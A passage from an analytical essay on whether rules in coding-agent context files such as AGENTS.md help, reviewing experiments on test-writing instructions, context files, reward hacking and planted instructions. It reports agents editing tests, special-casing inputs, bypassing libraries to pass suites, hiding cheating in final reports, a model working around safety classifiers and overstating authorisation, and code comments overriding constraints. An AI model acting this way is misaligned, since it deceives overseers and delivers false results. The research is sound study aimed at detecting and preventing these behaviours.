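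Chen and colleagues ran each version once per task and took the original runs from a public leaderboard. Some of those runs used other releases of the agent software, so they don't attribute the differences to the instructions alone. The results also don't show that tests are useless. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and the intervals are consistent with a loss of about 6 points. But for a model like GPT-5.2, an instruction to write test files seems to make it produce about a fifth more output for no visible gain.

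One likely reason is that the useful activity was seeing what the program does, and writing a test file was only one way to do that. In all five models that wrote enough files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which check a value automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on solved tasks where it wrote tests. An agent can print values without creating a file, and it can also run the project's existing tests. GPT-5.2 was probably already checking its work in these ways, in which case the instruction changed where it checked more than how much it learned.

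### From a test to a correct patch

Even when a test gives the agent new information, several things have to go right before the patch improves. Let s be the chance that the agent's first patch is correct. If the patch is wrong, the test detects the fault with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. If the patch is right, the test wrongly rejects it with probability f, and the agent then breaks it with probability b. The rule changes the success rate by

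(1 − s)·d·r − s·f·b.

With s = 0.6, d = 0.4, r = 0.4, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the gain is 4.6 points. If the tests detect only half as many faults (d = 0.2), the gain falls to 1.4 points. A rule that requires a test raises the number of tests but does not directly change any of these probabilities.

A test is a weak check on a patch when the same model writes both. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that the model can misread the issue in the same way both times, so the test accepts the wrong behaviour. They had an agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B repeatedly verify its own work on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 37.8% for a procedure that made a single attempt and 42.6% for one that simply retried. Repeated verification took more than four times as many steps as the single attempt, and 78–85% of the review passes changed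 no code.

Tests written by language models are often wrong as well. *REAgent* (2026) counts a test as correct if it fails on the original bug and passes once the reference fix is applied, and if tests of existing behaviour keep passing. Only 12.97% of tests met this standard when a model was simply asked to write them, against 23–46% with the paper's own method. The paper still reports that imperfect tests can improve results substantially, which is consistent with the formula as long as the tests catch more real faults than they report false ones.

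Some systems with testing built into their control program do improve results. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a program that makes the model write tests before code and then refine both. It consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with, and many of its remaining failures came from tests that missed a hidden defect. The test-driven system for building web applications in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) improved results with Claude Sonnet but not consistently with Qwen3.5. When Qwen3.5 also had to interpret the test failures, its wrong verdicts led the agent to make needless repairs, which is a case of f being too high.

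Mohsin and colleagues improved detection by running each test on both the patched and the original code. A test that passes on both can't distinguish a fix from the bug, so it earns no credit. This method, combined with a search over different places to edit, solved 52.8% of tasks in about half as many steps as eight separate attempts, which solved 46.8%. The paper's main figures don't separate the tests' contribution from the search's. Still, "show that the test fails without your change" seems a better rule than "write a test", because it requires evidence that the test can detect the fault.

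### Do test-first instructions cause regressions?

An often-repeated result suggests that test-first instructions do harm. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One version of the prompt told the agent to write tests before implementing the change. Another added a map showing which existing tests cover which source files. They counted regressions, meaning tests that passed before the agent's patch and failed after it.

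| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that smaller models need information about which tests to check more than they need a procedure. They suggest that the instructions crowded useful text out of the model's limited context and encouraged more ambitious changes.

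The rise from 6.08% to 9.94% depends on very few tasks. Three Django tasks, on which the patch broke every existing test, account for 603 of the 799 failures under test-first instructions. On two of those three, the default agent produced no patch, so it could not break any tests. Without the five tasks that the paper lists as having severe regressions, the rates are 1.84% for the default prompt, 1.59% for test-first instructions and 1.74% with the map. Nearly the same number of patches broke at least one test, 26 with the default prompt and 25 with test-first instructions.

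The severe failures are real and may matter more than small ones. But a single mistake can break every test in a module, and a few such mistakes are weak evidence of a difference between prompts. Alonso and colleagues report no significance tests and warn that the effect may not appear in stronger models. The experiment supports only the more modest conclusion that telling this agent to work test-first made it produce fewer patches and left the share of tasks solved at 31%.

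### What whole context files change

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the broadest experiment on context files, shows a similar pattern. It tested four models in their makers' own agent software: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The experiment used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects without context files. It also used CTXBENCH, a benchmark built for the study, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted the tasks both without a context file and with a model-generated one, and on CTXBENCH also with the developers' own. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed tests the agent never saw.

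| Benchmark and context file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, none | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| CTXBENCH, none | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| CTXBENCH, generated | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| CTXBENCH, developers' own | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

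Generated files lowered average success by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = .87) and by 1.8 points on CTXBENCH (p = .37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = .21). None of these changes is statistically significant, although the last result is compatible with a true gain of up to about 6 points.

The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = .038). The paper's introduction gives the gap as 7%, but the averages in the table differ by 4.2 percentage points, so the 7% makes sense only as a relative difference. A p-value of .038 is also not strong evidence, given four comparisons of success rates and one run per task.

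The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. According to the paper's text, the developers' files raised it by at most 19%, but that is the average of the four increases in the paper's cost table, and GPT-5.2's cost rose by about 42%.

The context files changed what the agents did, so disobedience doesn't explain the flat success rates. With a context file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of each project's own tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. A careful developer would approve of most of these changes.

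Gloaguen and colleagues also removed the testing section from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Cost per task fell significantly, by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Success fell by 1.5 points on CTXBENCH (p = .80) and rose by 3.4 on SWE-bench Lite (p = .099), so the testing instructions raised costs without a detectable benefit.

Hidden tests measure only whether the code works. If a context file requires a certain naming style or forbids a library, following it may be what the developers want without changing the score. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend context files for non-standard practices, and advise rigorous testing before relying on them to improve performance.

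### Missing skill or missing knowledge

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) investigated why such files don't raise success. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the full file in every prompt, and three times with topic files to consult when needed, which gave 288 usable results.

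Claude solved 53.3% of its runs without context and 55.6% with either the full file or topic files. Codex solved 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with topic files. Khatri estimates that any true difference is below 10 points for Claude and below 15 for Codex, but calls these bounds descriptive. With 17 tasks, the design would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The study's close look at the failures is more useful than its statistical evidence, which adds little to the case against context files.

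Khatri examined runs that failed only a few of the hidden tests, since one more piece of information might have made them pass. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but made a subtle error. In another, it had the relevant rule from the code but connected the check wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, and that the context files couldn't have supplied it. When both agents repeated two of the near misses, the full context file never turned a failure into a success.

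The diagnosis rests on one researcher's reading of four tasks, and his reading of one is debatable. The agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern. If the project always refreshes tokens early, a line saying so would be easy to write and might well have helped. The existing file evidently lacked that line, so this failure doesn't show that no file could have helped.

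Context did seem to help in one case. The context file of opshin, a compiler project, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run. That fell to 2.44 times with the full file in the prompt, and to 1.67 with the same text as a topic file. The average run also shortened from 2,689 seconds to just over 2,000. Khatri treats this as exploratory, since the pattern appeared in only three of the four tasks compared (p = .25), and Codex's running times didn't change. But the warning could plausibly work, because the agent can't tell from the code how long the suite takes, and knowing this gives it an obvious reason to run only the relevant tests.

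### Efficiency, correctness and facts the agent lacks

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable effect. Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex, attempted 124 small tasks from 10 projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (16.6%). Both changes were significant.

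This is consistent with the flat success rates, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness. They inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had made a serious attempt. An agent that finishes sooner may have found what it needed faster or may have checked less, and we can't tell which from running time. A maintainer who wants cheaper work of the same quality needs to measure quality as well.

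The findings on cost conflict. Lulla and colleagues found less output and shorter runs, while Gloaguen and colleagues found more steps, more reasoning and higher costs, even with a closely related model. Khatri suggests that Lulla and colleagues' gain reflects the mechanical cost of a longer prompt, but a longer prompt would increase token use, whereas output fell. Khatri also suggests that each group's tasks happened to suit a different family of agents, but describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-based, when only one of the four was.

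A more likely explanation is that the files and tasks differed. Lulla and colleagues kept only files that covered conventions, project structure and a project description, and only tasks that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. They think the files may have saved the agent from exploring. Files with more instructions about testing could have the opposite effect. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of file on the same tasks, so this explanation is still a guess.

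It does fit a broader distinction between facts the agent lacks and habits it is told to copy. A fact such as "the full suite takes 20 minutes" can change a decision that the agent would otherwise get wrong. A habit such as "write tests first" describes what good work looks like from outside, and the agent may already do the useful part of it. The same text can be more or less informative depending on what else is available. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, overviews of a project's structure did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. But when the researchers deleted all other documentation, so that generated context files no longer duplicated it, those files raised success on CTXBENCH by an average of 2.7%. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money.

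This suggests checking whether each line in a rules file gives the agent information it couldn't easily find itself. A test command with an unusual flag clearly does. "Think carefully about edge cases" doesn't, and a list of folders does only if nothing else in the project makes the structure clear.

### Why comparing projects doesn't settle the question

Comparing projects that have context files with projects that don't is no substitute for an experiment, even with plenty of data. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that context files were in force in 53.5% of the repositories. But developers decide whether to write these files, and those who do may also have better tests, more experience with agents or more time for maintenance. Any of these could improve results without the file. The team could therefore cause both the file and the good work, just as task difficulty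 caused both the tests and the success in the worked example.

The available outcomes also depend on the project. Developers merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones, and projects differed greatly in whether such requests drew any response. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect light reviewing. *Testing with Coding Agents* makes a similar point about which projects adopt agents. Differences between projects can hide or even reverse a real difference between agent-supported and human work, so the study compares the two within each project.

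A large number of pull requests doesn't solve this, and is worth less than it seems. Requests from one project resemble each other. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* puts the correlation at 0.39 for how long a request takes to resolve. With m requests per project and a correlation of ρ, n requests carry about as much information about differences between projects as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

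independent ones. A thousand requests from a hundred projects, ten from each, are then worth about 220. More data would narrow the uncertainty but leave the bias from the projects' own choices.

Comparing a project before and after it adopts a file removes the stable differences between teams, but a new model released in the same month, or the tendency to write rules just after a bad week, can still distort the result. Running the same tasks with and without the file, in random order and on the same version of the model, avoids all of these problems because the file is then the only systematic difference.

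### Predictions to test

To check one rule for the causal mode, a maintainer can run the same tasks with and without it and record how often the agent follows it, what each run costs, and how many tasks the agent solves, as judged by hidden tests. The comparison should include every run, even those in which the agent ignored the rule, because runs with and without compliance may differ in other ways. If adding the rule barely changes compliance, the experiment hasn't tested the behaviour. If compliance rises sharply and the share of solved tasks rises with it, over enough runs to rule out luck, the behaviour does contribute and the rule is worth keeping.

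An author can also replace the behaviour with the information it was supposed to provide. If the author requires a written plan because good plans name the affected files, one set of runs can include the plan rule and another can include a list of those files instead. If only the list raises success, the agent needed the information and gained nothing from writing a plan. If neither does, the agent is probably failing for another reason, perhaps because it lacks the kind of skill that was missing in Khatri's near misses.

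Under the causal mode, when a habit and good results share a cause, adding similar rules should keep changing the agent's behaviour and usually raise its costs, while the share of tasks solved stays about the same. An author who sees no improvement from "write a test for every change" may conclude that the rule was too weak and add "write the test first" and "test every edge case". The agent's logs will then look more like a careful developer's, but the hidden tests will fail about as often as before.

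## Checking who gains by satisfying only the words: the adversarial mode

In the adversarial mode, the agent or an outsider gains more by satisfying the words of a rule, or the check behind them, than by doing what the author wanted. An agent that writes a useless plan because a rule demands one gains nothing by it, so that case falls outside this mode. The agent may gain if training has given it an aim such as passing a check, and an outsider may gain by writing text for the agent to obey. A rule that stops one may not stop the other, because the agent exploits a gap between the author's words and the author's goal, while the outsider exploits the agent's readiness to follow written instructions.

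### What a prohibition does to the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and a test suite that it can see decides which ones count as solved. It solves 60 properly. On a quarter of the other 40 it takes a shortcut, such as editing a test, and the suite passes. The suite then shows

60 + 40 × ¼ = 70

tasks solved, while the truth is 60. The author notices an edited test and adds "Never edit a test to make it pass".

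| What the agent does about the ten shortcuts | Suite shows | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 70% | 60% |
| Stops, and reports ten failures | 60% | 60% |
| Stops, tries again and properly solves two of the ten | 62% | 62% |
| Switches to another shortcut on five of the ten | 65% | 60% |
| Switches to another shortcut on all ten | 70% | 60% |

If the agent stops and reports its failures, the rule has worked perfectly, but the visible score drops by 10 points, so an author who judges rules by their score would delete it. If the agent switches every time, the rule has achieved nothing, but it looks successful because the score doesn't drop and edited tests disappear from the logs.

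Now suppose a share w of the shortcuts survives each new prohibition by moving elsewhere. After n prohibitions, 10wⁿ points of false success remain. Three prohibitions cut the 10 points to 1.25 if w = 0.5, but only to 7.3 if w = 0.9.

A ban on editing tests still leaves coding agents other ways to cheat. The benchmark ImpossibleBench rewrites coding tasks so that nobody can pass their tests honestly. According to the summary in *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass anyway. They modify the tests, but they also change what a comparison operator does, record extra state, or write code that treats the tested input as a special case.

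### Tests that passed without the library

An agent can also pass a check honestly and still not deliver what the author asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot command-line agent a working React table component and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in Angular, another web framework. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted this three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs.

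The results were judged with a suite of 222 browser tests. In one condition the agents had no access to the suite. In the other two they could run it as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but never its code. The tests run on a demonstration page, so an agent with access could pass either by building a page that uses the library or by writing the tested behaviour into the page and leaving the library unused.

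Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, GPT-5.5 never ran the suite, and its library passed 161. Ma and colleagues then inspected four parts of each library: selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one of these parts was missing from the library or bypassed by the page.

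They confirmed the bypasses by replacing the library's code with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of those tests fail in a Claude run whose page did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent's closing message listed reusable parts.

The two conditions with access had different AGENTS.md files. One described the test tool "as a development aid, not as the goal". With that file, Claude's page used the library in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 bypassed it in both runs where it used the suite. With the looser file, Claude bypassed or omitted parts of the library in two of three runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in all three. The description of the tool may have helped Claude, but the looser file also left out other advice and told the agent to exit once the tests passed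 and it had covered the task. Chance could also easily produce a difference of two runs in three.

Access to the tests sometimes helped. Four Claude runs with access got a perfect score and produced a library that the page really used, a better result than any run without access. But even those four lacked the unit tests and package manifest that Claude included in every run without access.

### Models trained against codified rules

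Ma and colleagues used commercial agents as shipped, and could not say whether training had caused the behaviour. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, did the training themselves. They built 72 simulated environments, each with written regulations and a scoring rubric. The model proposed a plan in response to a prompt that never asked for loopholes, and a simulator based on Gemini 3 Flash scored the outcome. After each successful exploit, the program added a written rule, called a patch, against that loophole. Plans that violated a patch earned no reward, and compliant plans earned more the higher they scored.

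Thirty-two environments were based on real regulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced strategies that matched 61.25% of the missing amendments. Making penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many exploits the model eventually found. In five environments, the researchers continued for 100 rounds of training and patching, and the model kept finding more loopholes. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit, so the model adapted its plan to the new wording and kept the mechanism. But these later plans often scored low, which suggests that the patches made loopholes less rewarding even where they didn't close them.

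Training also made less difference than the headline result implies. Sampling many plans from the untrained model matched 53.75% of the historical amendments. In the 40 invented environments, the trained model did no better than the best search with the untrained model, scoring 52.0% against 52.4% in one set and 52.1% against 60.6% in the other. The historical loopholes are public record, so the model may have read about some of them. A language model seems able to find many gaps in a text before anyone rewards it for doing so, and reward then seems to keep it searching after someone closes a gap.

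The results come from simulated institutions and open-weight models that wrote plans without using tools, so they can't be used to estimate how often a coding agent exploits an AGENTS.md file. The selection process still applies to coding agents. If training keeps whatever behavior complies with the text and scores well, new text changes which behavior training finds next.

### How much an instruction not to cheat helps

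*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. In one, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up part of the answer. Doing so raises the public score but fails on new data. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts.

Anthropic has run a similar comparison on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, with and without a prompt against hacking.

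| Tasks | Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcuts | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| | All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Impossible coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
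| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction usually reduced cheating a little, reduced it a lot in two models, and sometimes came with more cheating. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the average fall in cheating, and four of the seven models showed no significant change. Kimi's low cheating rate is partly an artefact, because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The cheating rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

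Ozer and Nti (2026) report a much larger effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, from an experiment in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. The other five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3) cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts.

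The agent edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts. In the other 440, it changed its own solution to fit the bad test. The ban on editing tests therefore did not cover most of the cheating, but without runs that lacked the ban, we can't tell whether it caused agents to switch from one shortcut to the other.

Ozer and Nti then repeated part of the experiment, this time telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, that it should leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in 280 attempts. Under the same conditions without these instructions, the five cheating models had cheated 88% of the time.

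This analysis was exploratory and the tasks were tiny, but a drop from 88% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear which part of the instruction caused the drop. Ozer and Nti describe the instruction as one sentence about priority, but it also forbids the shortcut, names an alternative and makes honest failure acceptable.

The last of these may explain much of the contrast with Prasad and colleagues' result. They warned the agent against shortcuts but still asked for the best public score, so an agent that obeyed the warning had to accept a lower score. Ozer and Nti's instruction removed this conflict. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess. Someone could test it by adding "a lower score is acceptable" to the planted-shortcut tasks.

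Prohibitions may have worse side effects during training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers Anthropic research in which models that learned to trick their reward systems began to deceive and sabotage. The anti-hacking prompts were part of training, so the finding doesn't show that a line in AGENTS.md has this effect on a finished model.

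### Is the agent an adversary?

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the task file asked in every condition for reusable building blocks and not for monolithic demos, but the coding agents built the demos anyway. The user's intent was visible to them, which counts against the explanation in *The Check Becomes the Spec* (Crosley, 2026). That paper calls the effect "structural rather than motivational", because a coding agent knows its user's intent only through what the user makes visible. On this view, the behaviour needs no adversary and belongs to the extremal mode, because the agent has optimised for the test suite past the point where passing means good work.

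*Steering RL Training* raises a better objection, that incorrect tests may confuse a model about which instruction to follow. An experiment on cheating should therefore always reward the correct answer and leave the shortcut as an explicit choice. Ozer and Nti's result supports this, since the behaviour ended when they added an instruction stating the priority.

*Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic on an airline customer-service test in which the model found an indirect route to a modification that the policy barred. The model stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to block every route. Anthropic had also praised the original behaviour as creative problem solving, while noting that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking. Such a workaround can help the customer while going against what the airline intended.

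In 97% of the cheating attempts, two judge models agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between test and specification in its reasoning, so confusion doesn't explain what the agents left out of their reports. In 34% the agent called its own approach a hack or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether someone would notice. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cases, as one would expect of an agent that had resolved an ambiguity the wrong way. Gemini 3.6 Flash never did in 120 cases, and 64 of its reports presented the code as following the specification.

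Some agents also cheated less when told that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi's rate fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, while the other three agents' rates barely changed. The agents that cheated less may have been avoiding detection, but they may also have inferred from the mention of an auditor what the operator cared about.

Ma and colleagues are undecided about whether the agents show a failure of integrity or of competence. Their evidence for a failure of integrity is agents' notes about matching the tests, including a plan to implement "only the behavior the harness can observe". They also cite closing messages that describe a library the code doesn't contain, as if the agent hadn't noticed, which would suggest a failure of competence. But a false closing message is equally consistent with concealment, so it does little to distinguish the two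 explanations.

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of one model with and without the suspect training. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* makes this comparison with Hacker-Opus, a model deliberately trained to reward hack. Hacker-Opus took part in all the researchers' simulated replications of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, whereas the version from before that training never attacked. The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training contributed to the real incidents, but the comparison does show that training can give a model the aim.

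Ability alone isn't evidence of such an aim. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When asked to look for exploits of 13 new types, both models found about 35%. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B used them in fewer than 5%.

Taken together, these results suggest what to look for:

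| Evidence | Wording stretched beyond its range | Selection for passing the check |
|---|---|---|
| The author states the intent or the priority | The behaviour stops | One form stops and another appears |
| The agent's report | Describes what the agent did | Omits or disguises it |
| The same model without training that rewarded passing | Behaves much the same | Rarely does it |

On this evidence, the answer differs by model and task. Kimi's behavior in Ozer and Nti's tasks looks mostly like the first column. Gemini's disguised solutions look more like the second, even though a clear priority stopped them too.

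An agent can be an adversary in the second column without malice or plans of its own, simply because a constraint gets in the way of finishing its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such cases in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Anthropic also reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors.

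### When an outsider writes the text

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its author never wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and code comments, and an outsider can plant an instruction there. The agent has to judge from the text who wrote it, so the outsider only needs to make the instruction look legitimate. This kind of mistake can also happen without an attacker, as when the university lab's agent took an ambiguous "continue" as approval to install a tool.

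In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (March 2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested how far comments in a codebase can lead an agent to depart from its guidance. A constraint in AGENTS.md, which the agent software OpenCode placed in the system prompt, favoured one value over another, for example efficiency over security or the reverse. The agent then received 12 programming requests in random order. In half the experiments, the code contained comments opposing the constraint. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each completed ten runs per experiment.

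The study names three factors behind the violations:

- *Value alignment.* GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave up constraints that opposed security or privacy more readily than constraints that protected them. Grok drifted away from privacy instead.
- *Adversarial pressure.* Where agents broke a constraint at all, comments against it made violations much more common. On one constraint that put usefulness above privacy, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to almost complete violation.
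- *Accumulated context.* Violations tended to increase as a session went on. With a constraint that put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request.

The third factor is hard to separate from the second because, by a later request, the agent has both done more work and read more comments, and either could cause the drift. In the runs without comments, violations of a constraint that put convenience above security also rose for GPT-5 mini and Grok. A judge model detected no sign of intent in these violations, so they may have been failures of skill. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited, the codebases were small, and the constraints were somewhat contrived.

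A maintainer might welcome some of these violations. One constraint told the agent to write passwords directly into the code, and many people would want an agent to object. But the agent can't easily tell a colleague's real warning from an invented one, so anyone able to add comments could use a false security concern to override a legitimate instruction.

A rule such as "treat comments as information, not as instructions" can help an agent that had no view on how to treat comments. But it also makes the agent discount genuine warnings, and an outsider can still try different text. Models are getting better at resisting this. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is more robust than any of its earlier models on an external benchmark of planted instructions, which is not a claim of immunity. Where obeying the wrong text would be harmful, software should limit what the agent can do.

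### Whether the next rule will help

The maintainer can check whether a prohibition has worked by scoring the same runs twice, once with the tests the agent sees and once with hidden tests. In the worked example, 10 of 100 tasks pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. The maintainer should count all of these false passes, whatever shortcut produced them, because a search for edited tests will miss an agent that has switched to a different shortcut.

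False passes are also easier to measure than small gains in success. If the rule changed nothing and each task still had a 10% chance of a false pass, a run of 100 independent tasks would have no false passes only about once in 38,000 runs. The hidden tests have to be sound, since a faulty one makes good work look like a false pass.

If the logs show that the agent faced two instructions it could not both satisfy, the next rule should rank them and allow an honest failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a rule that bans several shortcuts at once and lets the agent abandon the task with an explanation. A version for the sample AGENTS.md file, closer to Ozer and Nti's wording, might read:

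```
- If a test contradicts the specification, follow the specification.
- Leave that test failing and explain the conflict in your report.
- An honest report of a failing test is an acceptable result.
```

This also fixes a problem with the file's first rule. That rule lets an agent commit only if every test passes, so the agent has no permitted way to hand over correct work when a test is wrong.

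In the adversarial mode, the effect of adding a rule depends on what causes the false passes. If the old wording left a real ambiguity, a rule that settles it should remove most false passes at once, and the agent's reports should begin to mention the conflicts. If training or another optimiser selects for passing the check and can find the next gap, a new prohibition should remove one shortcut from the logs but leave the number of false passes about the same.

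## Working out which mode explains a failure

Suppose an agent scores lower after its maintainer adds a rule. The cause could be bad luck, overuse of the rule, a useless habit or a shortcut. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how measures of language models fail, calls the four modes "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each label needs evidence of its mechanism as well as the symptom. The maintainer can gather that evidence with five tests, starting with the easiest.

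### Five tests, cheapest first

The maintainer should first check the session log to see whether the agent followed the rule, because the agent's own account isn't enough. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes ten sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4 was told to open each file individually. It agreed every time but bypassed the instruction in all ten. When nine people judged sessions from the agents' text alone, they correctly identified none of the 15 in which the agent had complied. These were older models, and newer ones may report their work more accurately, but reading the log takes only minutes. If the agent ignored the rule, the maintainer can look for another cause.

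The second test is to run the same tasks several times with and without the rule, because a single failure may be chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 model families, attributes some failures by capable agents to random drift that builds up during a run.

The next test uses a neutral file that is as long as the real one but contains no checkable rules. Extra text can do harm regardless of its content. *Aegis* (2025) reports that models that applied a domain rule correctly in isolation had more trouble following it when other information surrounded it. If the neutral file lowers the score as much as the real one, rewording the rule won't help.

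The maintainer can then vary the kind of task, the intensity of the behaviour and the model, one at a time. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal modes to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, so the trial needs some tasks like those the rule's author had in mind and some unlike them.

Finally, the maintainer should find out whether the agent's actions serve the goal or only satisfy the proxy. This requires a separate measure of the goal. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that if this measure reuses the proxy's test items or judge, the two will share errors and may agree when they shouldn't. A noisy measure of the goal can also make a sound proxy look broken.

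The table shows the result to expect if each mode explains the failure. It includes a column for conflicting rules because the failures they cause can look similar. These predictions extend Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions to written rules, and nobody has yet validated them on a collection of real failures.

| Test | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
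| Read the log | Compliance varies | Agent followed the rule, perhaps too far | Agent followed the rule | Agent satisfied the words or the check | Agent followed one rule and broke another |
| Repeat with and without the rule | Measured effect shrinks | Loss recurs on some tasks | Behaviour changes, results don't | Visible score exceeds hidden score | Loss recurs where both rules apply |
| Use a neutral file | About the same score as with the rule | No loss | Same results without the behaviour | False passes continue if training caused them | No loss |
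| Change the kind of task | No stable pattern | Loss on unfamiliar kinds | No gain where the habit adds nothing | False passes wherever the check has a gap | Loss only where the rules clash |
| Change the intensity | No stable pattern | Benefit rises, then falls | More of the behaviour, same results | Stricter ban, new shortcut | A stated priority ends the loss |
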